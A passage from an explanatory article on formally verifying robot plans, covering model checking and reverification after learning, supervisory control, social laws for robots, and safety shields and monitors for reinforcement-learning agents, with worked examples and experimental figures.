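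The faulty lander also breaks P2. After the first step of the earlier counterexample, the far rover has delivered and the lander has not received, so the automaton for ¬P is in "unanswered". The robots next perform F-deliver, I-deliver and L-transmit, which takes them to (COLLECTING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING). If they then perform F-collect, I-deliver and L-transmit, all three stay in the same states. They can repeat this step forever, with the intermediary rover trying to deliver to a lander that never stops transmitting. Like this one, a counterexample to a response property generally consists of a finite path followed by a cycle.

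Gordon's version of this check covers only the far rover's first delivery. Sending the automaton from "answered" back to "waiting" to cover later deliveries would make it accept harmless sequences, because it would pass through "unanswered" repeatedly even if the lander answered every delivery a step late. The difficulty arises because Gordon required the automaton to be deterministic, with only one possible next state at each step, which suited her storage of automata as tables. She reports that no deterministic automaton of this type can express the negation of the full response property, and argues that checking the first trigger was enough in her experiments.

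### How the cost grows

The number of joint states is the product of the numbers of states in the individual plans, so it grows exponentially with the number of robots. In Gordon's larger experiments, three agents had 45 states each, which gives 45³ = 91,125 joint states. With 12 joint actions, the transition table has more than a million entries. A fourth agent with 45 states and a choice of two actions would raise the totals to about 4.1 million joint states and more than 98 million table entries.

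On a workstation in 2000, Gordon's program took about 0.19 seconds to form the product for three such agents and 0.21 seconds to search it for forbidden actions. Response properties could take far longer to check. The search for bad cycles took about 0.18 seconds when the plans contained no violations, but it averaged 48 minutes in another set of runs, where random changes to the plans had introduced errors. The program looked for every violation instead of stopping at the first, and in those runs it found more than 12,000 on average.

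Researchers had already found ways to check much larger systems without visiting their states one at a time. Gordon cites a system with 10¹²⁰ states, which Burch and colleagues checked in 1994. One important technique describes a set of states compactly instead of listing them. In the rover example, the expression "the lander is not transmitting" covers eight of the twelve joint states. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, compare this to writing 123 with three digits instead of 123 strokes. A program can represent very large sets of states this way by using a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a logical expression.

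The saving depends on how regular the system is, because an irregular set of states may have no short description. Gordon cautioned that many of the reduction techniques available in 2000 worked only for certain systems and that few were fully automatic. Symbolic techniques have since become standard in the study of supervisory control, but Wonham and colleagues still describe methods that can require exponential effort when many components interact. The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a program can check a system. A system with 10¹²⁰ well-organised states may be easier to check than a far smaller one whose parts interact irregularly.

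### Computing a supervisor

A model checker determines whether a finished plan obeys the rule. Supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in their 1987 paper, starts from everything the machines could do and computes the restrictions that make them obey the rule. Control engineers did not welcome the idea at first. Wonham and colleagues recall that an anonymous reviewer said finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the paper was accepted only at the third journal.

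As in the kitchen example, uncontrollable events limit what a supervisor can enforce. Let B be the set of event sequences that the machines can produce without supervision, and let K be the subset that the designer accepts, where every beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. A supervisor can enforce exactly K if K is not empty and meets the following condition for every sequence s and every uncontrollable event u:

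if s ∈ K and su ∈ B, then su ∈ K

Here su is the sequence s followed by u. An example in the Ramadge and Wonham survey can show how a program shrinks K when the condition fails. Two users share one resource. Each user is idle, requesting the resource or using it, so the pair has nine joint states. Only one user changes state at a time. Suppose the rule is that the two users must never use the resource at the same time.

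If the supervisor can stop a user from starting to use the resource, it only has to exclude the state where both are using it, and the other eight states remain available. Suppose instead that the supervisor can block requests but cannot stop a user who has made one from starting. The program removes the state where both are using the resource. It must also remove the two states where one is using it and the other is requesting it, because an uncontrollable event leads from each of them to the forbidden state. It then removes the state where both are requesting, which can lead uncontrollably to either of those two. Five states remain, and the supervisor must block every request unless the other user is idle.

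This is the least restrictive supervisor, since it allows the largest enforceable subset of K. Being less restrictive matters because a supervisor that disables every controllable event will often satisfy a safety rule but prevent any useful work. Ramadge and Wonham also let the designer mark the states in which a task is complete. A supervisor is "nonblocking" if the machines can always reach a marked state. The supervisor here is nonblocking because both users can always return to idle.

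Machines that can finish a task may still never finish it. A basic supervisor can stop the lander from transmitting at the wrong time, as P1 requires, but it cannot make the lander receive. Wonham and colleagues note that engineers can model forced actions within the theory. The later "shields" for learning systems also intervene at run time.

If the automaton for the machines has m states and the one for the acceptable behaviour has n, the computation needs at most mn rounds and takes polynomial time. But m grows exponentially with the number of machines, as in model checking. Ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million joint states.

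One remedy is to compute a separate supervisor for each rule and run them all together, allowing an event only if every supervisor allows it. This can greatly reduce the computation. However, two supervisors that each leave the machines able to finish their work may together leave them stuck, and ruling out such conflicts can take exponential effort. Another remedy is to compute a supervisor for a simplified model that keeps only the significant events. The real system will be more restricted than necessary if the simplification loses too much information, but a model that keeps enough may no longer be small.

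The theory also becomes harder when the supervisor cannot observe every event. There may then be no single least restrictive solution, because two sets of permitted behaviour can each be enforceable while their union is not. Enforcing the union might require the supervisor to react differently to two histories that produce the same observations.

### Traffic laws for robots

Both methods assume that someone has a description of all the machines together. In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. Nobody could reprogram them all whenever one joined or left. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed that designers instead agree on "social laws" in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid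 head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation at each encounter.

Their test case is an n-by-n grid where robots receive destinations at unpredictable times and must never occupy the same point. The simplest law makes every robot follow one winding route through the whole grid without stopping. The robots need no sensors and cannot collide, because they all advance together. But on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot might travel 9,999 steps to reach the point next to it.

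A more permissive law requires robots that can detect others one point away. It defines a coarse network of one-way roads on the grid. The robot that reaches a junction first has priority, and robots may change direction only a limited number of times before leaving the network. Within each block between the roads, every robot follows a prescribed pattern of waiting and moving that keeps it clear of the others. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that no collisions occur. If the grid is large and the robots are few relative to its size, a robot that could reach a destination alone in t steps needs at most about t + 2n. A journey of n steps therefore takes up to about three times as long as on an empty grid. The robots can choose which destinations to visit and in what order, which the winding route hardly allows.

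Shoham and Tennenholtz then asked whether a program could find such laws. They define a social law as a set of constraints, each forbidding an action in certain states. The designer also selects "focal" states that agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a plan that obeys the law and is guaranteed to take it from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A law can fail this test because it lets other agents get in the way or because it forbids actions the agent needs.

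Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can have. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof translates 3-SAT into a search for social laws. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". For each clause, the agent must take one step along a path, and each of the clause's three alternatives corresponds to an action that could take it forward. The action for x works only if the law forbids the action for "not x", and vice versa. A law that lets the agent complete the path therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause.

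This also helps explain why the problem is harder than computing a supervisor, which takes polynomial time in the number of states. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm can keep removing unacceptable behaviour because a restriction never changes what the remaining events do. Under a social law, forbidding one action can make another one work. For example, a left turn at a junction might end in a collision if other drivers do as they like, but it succeeds if they obey the traffic rules. There may then be no single most permissive law, and the designer may have to choose between incompatible ones. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) later studied useful laws that impose as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt more freely if their abilities or goals change.

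Designers need to find a law only once, before the robots start work, which makes the difficulty less serious. Some cases are also easier. A program can find a useful law in polynomial time if an agent's state consists of a few largely independent components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. The problem is also tractable if only a limited number of transitions can change each state, the number of focal states is fixed, and a short plan with a predictable route connects every pair of focal states. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that dropping any one of the requirements on focal states, route or length makes this second case NP-complete again.

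The guarantee against collisions depends on every robot obeying the law, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a disobedient one could do. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if different designers build the agents, some might consider a law irrational to follow. For example, a robot in a hurry could save time by driving the wrong way down an empty road, and its designer might be right that this usually doesn't cause a collision. Computing a law in advance also assumes that the designers know what the robots can do and that these abilities will not change.

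## Rechecking the rules after a robot has learned

Robots sometimes have to change their plans while working, for example when a transmitter breaks or a rover meets a situation nobody planned for. But a model checker's result applies only to the plan it checked. Gordon, who later returned to this problem as Diana Spears in *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (2006), wanted agents that could learn while working, keep obeying their rules, and still react in time. She acknowledged that these aims seem to conflict, since learning makes behaviour harder to predict and checking takes time that a robot may not have.

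Gordon gives a September 1991 failure in New York as an example of a change with unforeseen effects. By her account, the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid to relieve a shortage of electricity. The local supply overloaded, AT&T lost power, and the failure spread through the national communications network as far as air traffic control. People made that change, but Gordon expected software to make more and more such changes automatically.

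### The cycle of checking and learning

Gordon's agents work in a cycle:

1. A designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm produces them in a simulated environment. The algorithm starts from random plans, makes random changes, and keeps the plans that best achieve the agent's goals.
2. A model checker tests the plans against the rules, and a person or program repairs any that fail.
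3. The agents start work.
4. An agent changes its plan to cope with something new.
5. One agent checks the changed plan again, which Gordon calls reverification.
6. If the plan fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan in some other way, using the counterexample as a guide.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat as long as the agents work. Each agent makes one small change at a time, and agents in a group take turns. If the rovers and the lander share one joint plan, the robot with the most computing power, such as the lander, makes the changes and sends the others a copy. If each robot has its own plan, it makes its own changes, and the lander recombines the plans and rechecks the result.

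Normally every change calls for another check, so the simplest way to save time is to find changes that don't need one. A safe learning operator is a kind of change that is certain not to make a plan break any rule in a given class that it obeyed before.

### How learning changes a plan

Each transition in a plan has a set of actions that take the robot along it. Gordon defines four basic operators, which add actions to these sets or remove them. She also defines two-step moves, which take an action off one transition and put it on another that starts in the same state. After a move, the robot can still take that action, but it ends up in a different state. Gordon thinks that any method of learning plans of this type will probably consist of these operators.

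| Operator | What it does | Always preserves, in a single plan | Always preserves, when robots have separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | removes a transition | every rule | every rule |
| Specialise | removes some of a transition's actions | every rule | every rule |
| Add | creates a transition | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Generalise | puts more actions on an existing transition | no guarantee | no guarantee |
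| Move to an existing transition | redirects an action to a state that the robot could already enter from there | invariance properties | no guarantee |
| Stay | redirects an action so that the robot remains in the same state | invariance properties | no guarantee |
| Move to a new transition | redirects an action to a state that the robot could not enter directly from there | no guarantee | no guarantee |

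A single practical change can involve several of these operators. Suppose the far rover may no longer take the action F-collect in its COLLECTING state. This deletes the transition from COLLECTING back to itself and specialises the transition to DELIVERING, which the rover can now take only by performing F-deliver.

"Stay" is useful when a robot can't go where its plan would send it. If the intermediary rover gets stuck at the lander, for example, it can adopt a temporary plan in which every action keeps it in DELIVERING. The rover is already in that state when it changes its plan, so DELIVERING must also become an initial state.

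### Why removing behaviour preserves every rule

Let S be a plan that satisfies some rule, and let S′ be the same plan after the agent has deleted or specialised a transition. The proof that S′ satisfies the rule takes three steps:

1. Take any infinite sequence of actions that S′ allows. It follows a path of transitions through S′, starting in an initial state.
2. Deleting and specialising only remove things, so every transition on this path also exists in S and carries the same action there. S therefore allows the sequence too, which means that Lang(S′) ⊆ Lang(S).
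3. Every sequence in Lang(S) satisfies the rule, so this one does as well.

The argument holds for any rule and a plan of any size. For example, the lander can stop using a damaged transmitter by deleting the action L-transmit, and no robot has to recheck the rules.

Gordon argues that the result also holds for response properties, because deleting a transition between a trigger and its response removes the whole sequence, including the trigger, so no trigger is left unanswered.

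This is correct for the formal language, but it can mislead a designer. Suppose the kitchen robot has a small plan with two states, IDLE and COOKING. In IDLE, it can wait, which leaves it in IDLE, or switch on the stove, which takes it to COOKING. In COOKING, it can only switch off the stove, which takes it back to IDLE. The rule is that whenever the robot switches the stove on, it eventually switches it off. Now suppose the robot deletes the transition from COOKING to IDLE. No infinite sequence passes through COOKING any more, because the robot can do nothing there. The language contains only the sequence in which the robot waits forever, and that sequence obeys the rule. A real robot following this plan could still switch on the stove and then be unable to switch it off.

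Gordon rules out such dead ends by assuming that the learning program keeps every plan "complete", so that an agent always has a next state. Under that assumption, the theorem provides the guarantee designers want, because anything the robot does is the beginning of an infinite sequence that the original plan also allowed. But the theorem holds even without the assumption, so designers can't tell from the proof whether a learning program has violated the assumption.

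### The cost of learning only by removal

A change is safe for every rule only if it adds no new behaviour. If a change lets the robot carry out even one new sequence of actions, a rule forbidding that sequence held before the change and fails after it. A robot that skips all rechecking can therefore safely learn to stop doing things, but not to do anything new. The lander can stop using its broken transmitter without a recheck, but the rules must be rechecked before it starts using a spare.

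An agent that keeps learning like this will do less and less. The limiting case is a plan that allows no sequences, which satisfies every rule because it contains nothing that could break one. Gordon says the learning program must check that the plan isn't empty, but she left efficient ways to check to later work.

That check would also miss some useless plans. The kitchen robot's faulty plan is not empty, since the robot can wait forever. Ramadge and Wonham's requirement that a system be nonblocking would detect the fault if the designer marks IDLE as the state in which a task is complete, because the robot cannot return to IDLE from COOKING. But a plan in which the robot only waits would pass even this test. The rules specify what the robot must avoid, so a designer needs a separate measure of whether it still does its job. Gordon's evolutionary algorithm has such a measure, a score for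 how well a plan achieves the agent's goals.

### Why moves preserve invariance properties but not response properties

Moving an action can create new sequences, so the proof for deletion doesn't apply. Moves to an existing transition, and moves that keep the robot where it is, still preserve every invariance property of a single plan:

1. The robot could already take the moved action in the same state.
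2. The action now leads to a state that the robot could already reach, either because a transition to it existed or because the robot is already there.
3. The move therefore makes no new state and no new action reachable.
4. An invariance property forbids certain actions wherever they occur. None of the actions that the robot could reach before was forbidden, so none of those it can reach now is forbidden either.

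A move to a new transition can fail at the second step. Suppose the kitchen robot's plan still contains a DEEP-FRYING state, in which the robot heats a pan of oil. The owners have banned this, and the plan complies only because no transition leads to that state. If the robot redirects "switch on" from COOKING to DEEP-FRYING, it can heat the oil, even though the state and its actions were already in the plan. Gordon proves that an operator is guaranteed to preserve invariance properties if and only if it can never make a new action reachable.

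Response properties also depend on what happens after an action. In the original kitchen plan, suppose the robot uses "stay" to redirect "switch on" from COOKING back to IDLE. It can now switch on the stove, remain in IDLE, and keep pressing the same switch forever. It does nothing it didn't do before, so every invariance property still holds, but it may never switch the stove off. Gordon gives an abstract example of the same kind. Any of the two-step moves can create an endless loop like this one, so none is guaranteed to preserve response properties.

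### Robots that learn separately

When each robot changes its own plan, the rules still apply to the robots' combined behaviour. The robots can take a joint action only if each of their plans allows it, so removing an action from one plan can only remove joint actions from the product. Removing behaviour therefore remains safe, and the robots don't need to form the product again.

Gordon uses the lander to show why the moves lose their guarantee. Suppose the lander uses "stay" to remain in TRANSMITTING after L-transmit and I-receive, instead of going to RECEIVING as before. This recreates the faulty lander described earlier. The lander gains no new state or action of its own, but the three robots can now break P1, the rule against delivering to a transmitting lander.

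Generalising has a similar problem. Two robots may each have a transition, but no joint action that takes both at once. If one robot adds another action to its transition, the two may then have an action in common, which creates a new transition in the joint plan. A robot that sees only its own plan therefore cannot tell whether its change is only local or has also added a transition to the joint plan.

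### Rechecking only what changed

For the remaining changes, Gordon wrote programs that reuse the results of the last check. In 1994, Sokolsky and Smolka had already published an incremental model checker for rechecking software after people edit it, but it handled a single system, not several agents whose plans have to be combined.

Gordon stores the joint plan as a table with a row for each joint state and a column for each joint action. Suppose there are three robots with 45 states each, and one robot changes which state it moves to from one particular state under one joint action. Only the rows that contain that starting state can change, and only in that action's column, so the program has to update 45 × 45 = 2,025 entries in a table of more than a million.

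The program then searches again from the changed rows that the previous search reached, taking the changed action first, because the change cannot affect anything before that point. For an invariance property, the program can also skip states that it searched last time, because it has already checked their actions. It can't do this for a response property, because a state it has already searched may now follow a trigger whose required response has not yet occurred.

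In the worst case, the change opens up a large part of the joint plan and the new search takes as long as a full one. Gordon's proof that the search finds every new violation covers invariance properties and rules about later events, such as response properties. It does not cover rules about earlier events, such as "every deletion is preceded by a backup", which a softbot's owner might well want.

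The program can use a much faster test when the agents share one plan and the change only generalises a transition. The state at the end of that transition was already reachable, so the rest of the plan works as before and the program only has to examine the newly allowed actions. For an invariance property, it checks whether any of them is forbidden, which always gives the right answer.

For a response property, the test depends on the actions that were already on the transition. If all of them were responses, this transition may have supplied the response to an earlier trigger, so the new actions must all be responses too. If at least one was not a response, the robot could already take the transition without responding and the rule still held. Any required response must therefore come elsewhere, and the new actions need not be responses. In both cases, the test rejects any new action that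 is a trigger.

Every change that passes this test is safe, but the test also rejects some safe changes. Suppose the kitchen robot presses "off" when the food is ready and again before it leaves the kitchen. It then learns that it could replace the first press with another stir of the pot. The second press would still turn the stove off, but the test rejects the change because it replaces a response, and the test does not check later actions. The test would also reject any new way of switching on the stove, even if the robot always switched it off a moment later.

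### How much time rechecking saved

Gordon tested the programs on randomly generated plans. Each run used three agents with 12 joint actions, and each agent's plan had 25 or 45 states. She used five invariance properties and five response properties and ran each algorithm six times per property, for a total of 30 runs per algorithm and plan size. The algorithms she compared ran on the same plans with the same changes.

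In one set of runs, the agents had separate plans, and one agent randomly changed a single entry in its table. The table in this section gives the average times in milliseconds. It lists the two stages separately because some of Gordon's printed totals do not equal the sum of their parts.

| Stage | Full check, 25 states | Incremental, 25 states | Full check, 45 states | Incremental, 45 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
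| Invariance: forming or updating the joint plan | 31.6 | 0.21 | 192.8 | 0.62 |
| Invariance: searching it | 24.9 | 0.17 | 211.9 | 0.53 |
| Response: forming or updating the joint plan | 97.3 | 0.57 | 587.5 | 1.79 |
| Response: searching it | 24.1 | 9.0 | 183.4 | 90.8 |

With 45 states, the incremental programs updated the joint plan more than 300 times as fast as the full program formed it, and searched it for forbidden actions about 400 times as fast. The search for missing responses was only twice as fast, presumably because the program had to revisit states it had already searched. (Gordon's "speedup" figures divide the incremental time by the full time, so smaller numbers are better.) None of the random changes in these runs broke a rule.

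The largest speed-up came in another set of runs, in which the agents shared a joint plan and generalised one of its transitions. For response properties and 45-state plans, the full search averaged 2,870 seconds (about 48 minutes) and the fast test took 6 microseconds, making it nearly half a billion times faster. The full search took about 30 times as long with 45 states as with 25, whereas the fast test took roughly the same time for both.

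However, the two programs did very different amounts of work. The fast test compared a few sets drawn from the 12 joint actions and gave a single verdict, while the full search looked for every violation in plans that contained thousands of them on average. In the first set of runs, the full search found no violations and took 183 milliseconds. The fast test would be roughly 30,000 times faster than that, which is probably a better estimate of the time an agent saves when its change is harmless.

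The general incremental search took 2,424 seconds here, about 16 per cent less than the full search, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the large saving depended on knowing exactly what kind of change the agent had made. Invariance properties were easier to recheck. On the larger plans, both the fast test and the general incremental search took 2 or 3 microseconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the full search.

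The fast response test sacrificed accuracy for speed. It rejected about 22 of the 30 changes at each plan size. A third of its verdicts were wrong for the 25-state plans and half were wrong for the 45-state plans, and every mistake was a rejection of a safe change. Gordon argued that these mistakes matter less than they seem to, because an agent can test many changes until one passes and still finish long before a full search has checked the first.

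This argument works only if the agent has many equally good changes to choose from. If a robot has to learn a new action that counts as a trigger, it will fail the test however often it tries, because the test rejects all new triggers. Gordon suggests running the general search whenever the fast test rejects a change, which would remove the false alarms but could bring back the long delays.

Gordon also removed every trigger from the plans so that each one would satisfy its response property before learning. The properties therefore held only because nothing ever required a response, and a change could break them only by introducing a trigger. These runs measure how quickly a program can recheck a plan, but they don't show how often learning would interfere with responses that a working robot already relies on.

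Gordon also built a version in which the rovers evolve their plans together, and reported significant speed-ups without giving figures. In another program, two agents played a board game and one of them rechecked its strategy as it evolved. She described the early results as encouraging.

### Changes that rechecking does not cover

Gordon assumed that the set of actions stays the same, and dealt with changes to that vocabulary in a separate 1998 paper. A rule can only cover actions in its vocabulary. If the intermediary rover learned to toss samples to the lander, a rule against I-deliver during transmission would not apply to tossing until somebody decided that it counts as delivering.

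She also designed the cycle for an environment that changes gradually, where making one small change to the plan at a time is enough. After an abrupt change in the environment, an agent might have to alter many transitions at once. She left open whether it should recheck after each alteration or only at the end. If it rechecks each time, it may reject a useful series of alterations because one of the intermediate plans breaks a rule, even though it would never run that plan.

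An abrupt change can also make the rules themselves unworkable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) describes a method that detects when the environment no longer behaves as the designers assumed, then rewrites the formal specification while the system runs. The method weakens the system's goals only when it has to, and as little as possible. This keeps the system working, but its proof of compliance then applies to a different specification from the one its designers wrote.

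Gordon's method does not handle deadlines or plans whose actions have random results. Later model checkers can calculate probabilities. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a language model writes lists of rules for controlling a system, and the probabilistic model checker PRISM verifies them. If a check takes longer than 15 minutes, the rule list counts as unverified, so checking time still limits what such a system can adopt, as it did in 2000.

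The largest gap in the cycle is the last step, repair. Gordon's programs can detect that a changed plan is unsafe, but the paper doesn't explain how to fix it. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) describes a similar cycle centred on repair. The controller is a finite set of symbolic rules. When a diagnostic test fails, a program looks up a corresponding edit, which can add a rule, delete one, or change its priority. The program then tests the repaired controller in simulations that weren't used to choose the repair.

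Garrone tested this on a simplified problem in which a firm with limited money has to manage its stock, and found three outcomes. No single edit could repair failures caused by a shortage of resources. Some edits helped partly, but the procedure rejected them because the controller still broke a threshold or a safeguard. A single edit did repair one failure, in which order sizes fluctuated too much. This success is weaker evidence for the procedure because Garrone had caused the failure by removing a rule that smoothed out the orders, so at least one single-edit repair had to exist.

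The retest is also weaker than Gordon's reverification. Simulations can show that a repaired controller fails, but they cover only the runs that somebody tries, whereas a model checker covers every sequence the plan allows. However, Garrone's procedure needs only a simulator, not a complete model of the controller's possible behaviour.

Garrone's smoothing rule also shows how easily one could misapply the theorem about deletion. Deleting a transition from one of Gordon's plans always reduces what the robot can do, but deleting a rule from a rule-based controller can allow behaviour the controller never showed before, because that rule may have been suppressing others. An engineer who wants the guarantee therefore has to show that an edit removes behaviour, not just that it shortens the program.

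## Blocking unsafe actions while a policy learns

Gordon's programs could recheck a plan quickly because each change affected only a few entries in a table of transitions. A policy stored in a neural network has no such table. The network calculates each action from its inputs and many numerical weights, and the same weights help determine the actions in many different states. One training update adjusts many of them slightly, so it can change what the agent does in states unrelated to its latest experience. A program could not recheck only the changed behaviour, because the changes to the weights do not identify the affected states.

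Researchers can analyse some networks after training. Fulton and Platzer (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that this is appropriate when mistakes during learning do no harm, but not when the system must behave safely while it learns. The difference matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more numerical reward. Without safeguards, the agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it.

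A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one from a formal rule and a simple world model before training begins. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent carries out, so nobody has to verify the network, which may even learn to select dangerous actions.

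### Computing a shield

The construction has four steps:

1. A program translates the rule, which must be a safety property, into an automaton with an error state for violations.
2. The designer supplies a second automaton, called an abstraction, which describes what the agent may observe after each action. It needs no probabilities and can omit everything that has no bearing on the rule, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
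3. The program combines the two automata and treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. It removes the states that break the rule, then repeatedly removes any state where every available action could lead to a state already removed. The states that remain form the "winning region".
4. While the agent runs, the shield keeps track of the current state and permits only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

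The third step closely resembles the computation of a supervisor, with the environment's moves taking the place of uncontrollable events.

A small tank shows why a shield has to check more than the next step. The tank has levels 0 to 4, and the rule forbids levels 0 and 4. In each step, the level rises by 0 or 1 if the pump is on and falls by 0 or 1 if it is off. Once started, the pump must run for at least two steps. The model must therefore record whether the pump is off, must run for another step, or has run long enough to stop. These three pump conditions and five levels give 15 states.

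The program first removes the six states with level 0 or 4. It then removes the one state with no safe action, in which the level is 3 and the pump must keep running, so the level could rise to 4. Each of the remaining eight states has at least one safe action, and the table shows which actions the shield permits.

| Level | Pump is off | Pump must run another step | Pump may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
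| 1 | start | keep running | keep running |
| 2 | stay off | keep running | keep running or stop |
| 3 | stay off | (removed) | stop |

The shield forbids starting the pump at level 2, even though the next level will be 2 or 3 and the rule allows both. If the level rises to 3, the pump still has to run for another step, which could take the level to 4. A program that checked only the next step would permit the start and could then have no safe action to substitute. The level might not rise, and the tank might not overflow, but the shield has to account for every outcome the model allows.

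In this tank, the agent has a choice in only one of the eight states, so it has almost nothing to learn. A larger tank leaves it more to learn. In the example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The agent's task is to save heating energy. It can learn by experiment how energy use depends on the water level, and the shield works without this information.

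Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule. If the system starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, and at least one action is always permitted. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would have a non-zero chance of leading to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

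### Training with a shield

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or wait for the agent's choice and replace it if necessary. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, the designer can penalise the agent for proposing an unsafe action or give it the reward for the replacement action. In both cases the shield must stay on after training, because penalties don't ensure that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and without penalties, training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing them.

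If the agent offers no safe alternative, the original shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead uses safe simulations to favour actions with better prospects. In its gridworld experiments, looking a short way ahead could be enough to find the best path. The safety guarantee still depends on a model of the environment.

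Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a neural network that was learning to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. The network received the car's position and heading, while the shield only needed input on which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds, and a larger network would not have made it any harder. Without the shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The shield prevented all crashes and sped up learning.

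### Checking whether the model still fits

The abstraction may be wrong. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. For the 602-state game, the program merges all such cases into one state in which the agent has already won, so the shield permits every action from then on. If a leak took the small tank from level 3 to level 1 in one step, a shield built this way would stop blocking anything, and the agent could leave the pump off until the tank was empty.

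Fulton and Platzer build a check of the model against reality into their method. Their models combine a controller's discrete decisions with differential equations for continuous motion. An engineer uses a theorem prover to show that a controller with several permitted actions is safe, and a program derives two monitors from the verified model. The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the last observed movement fits the equations. While the movement fits, the agent may choose only among the verified actions. If it doesn't, the agent may try any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe.

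If the real environment always behaves as the model allows, every state the agent reaches is provably safe, including during training. This guarantee does not hold when the environment departs from the model, even with the monitor, because the monitor detects a departure only after it has happened. The robot may already have crashed during the unexpected movement.

Their experiment used a simulated car that learns to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. After 100,000 training steps, they tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them and the monitored policy from none. But the monitored policy was still not much use as cruise control, because it lost the lead car from 12,375 starting states and followed it properly from only 473, or less than 4 per cent. The ordinary policy followed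 it properly from 72. Fulton and Platzer write that monitoring reduced the number of cases in which the car fell behind, but their figures show a large increase.

In a further test, the distance between the cars shifted by two units with 5 per cent probability, which broke the model's assumptions. After the same amount of training, the monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. In another version, the agent received a reward for returning to states that the model described. When the disturbance had a probability of 50 per cent, this reward reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. These results are encouraging, but there is no proof that guarantees them.

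A model that allows for every possible disturbance can make a shield too cautious. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, with Platzer among the co-authors, describe shields that become more permissive as the system takes measurements. One of their examples builds on a train that must stop before a point e on the track. If the train is at position x with speed v, it may accelerate only if:

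x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

Here T is the longest time until the next decision, A is the acceleration, and B is the braking rate. The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for T seconds and then braked. If the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, T is one second, and A and B are both 1 metre per second squared, it needs 241 metres of clear track before it may accelerate. If the brakes are guaranteed to deliver only half that rate, it needs about 462 metres. As measurements raise the guaranteed rate, the required distance shrinks.

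The engineer proves the shield safe once for a whole family of models, so the train only has to update the model's numbers. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. It holds only if the equations have the right form and the engineer knows the noise's distribution. In another example, where the slope of the track is unknown, the engineer must also know a limit on how quickly the slope's effect can change along the track.

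### Shields that allow some risk

The original kind of shield blocks any action that could force a violation later, however unlikely the violation is. In many settings this rules out almost every action. A probabilistic shield is instead meant to keep the risk of a violation below a chosen limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no such shield can have both of the original's advantages: keeping every policy within the limit and leaving unchanged every policy that already complies.

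The proof uses a small example. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a robot enters room A or room B. In each room, the robot can take a safe action or a dangerous one that is certain to cause an accident, and the limit on the probability of an accident is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms complies, but a policy that takes it in both does not. When the robot proposes the dangerous action in room A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in room B. If the shield permits the action in both rooms, it lets through a policy that always causes an accident. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that complied.

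A common compromise blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a certain factor. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk, because several permitted actions can together exceed the intended limit. They also construct shields that guarantee a limit and gradually permit more behaviour as they process recorded histories. These shields require a known model, including its probabilities.

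*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a budget of permitted risk. Before each step, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states, and the expected amount must not exceed what it has left. In the coin example, the budget starts at 0.5. The agent can assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. Each of the two compliant policies can therefore run unchanged. The agent commits to its choice before the coin lands, which gives the shield information it lacks in the setting of the impossibility proof, so the two results are consistent.

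### Learning the probabilities

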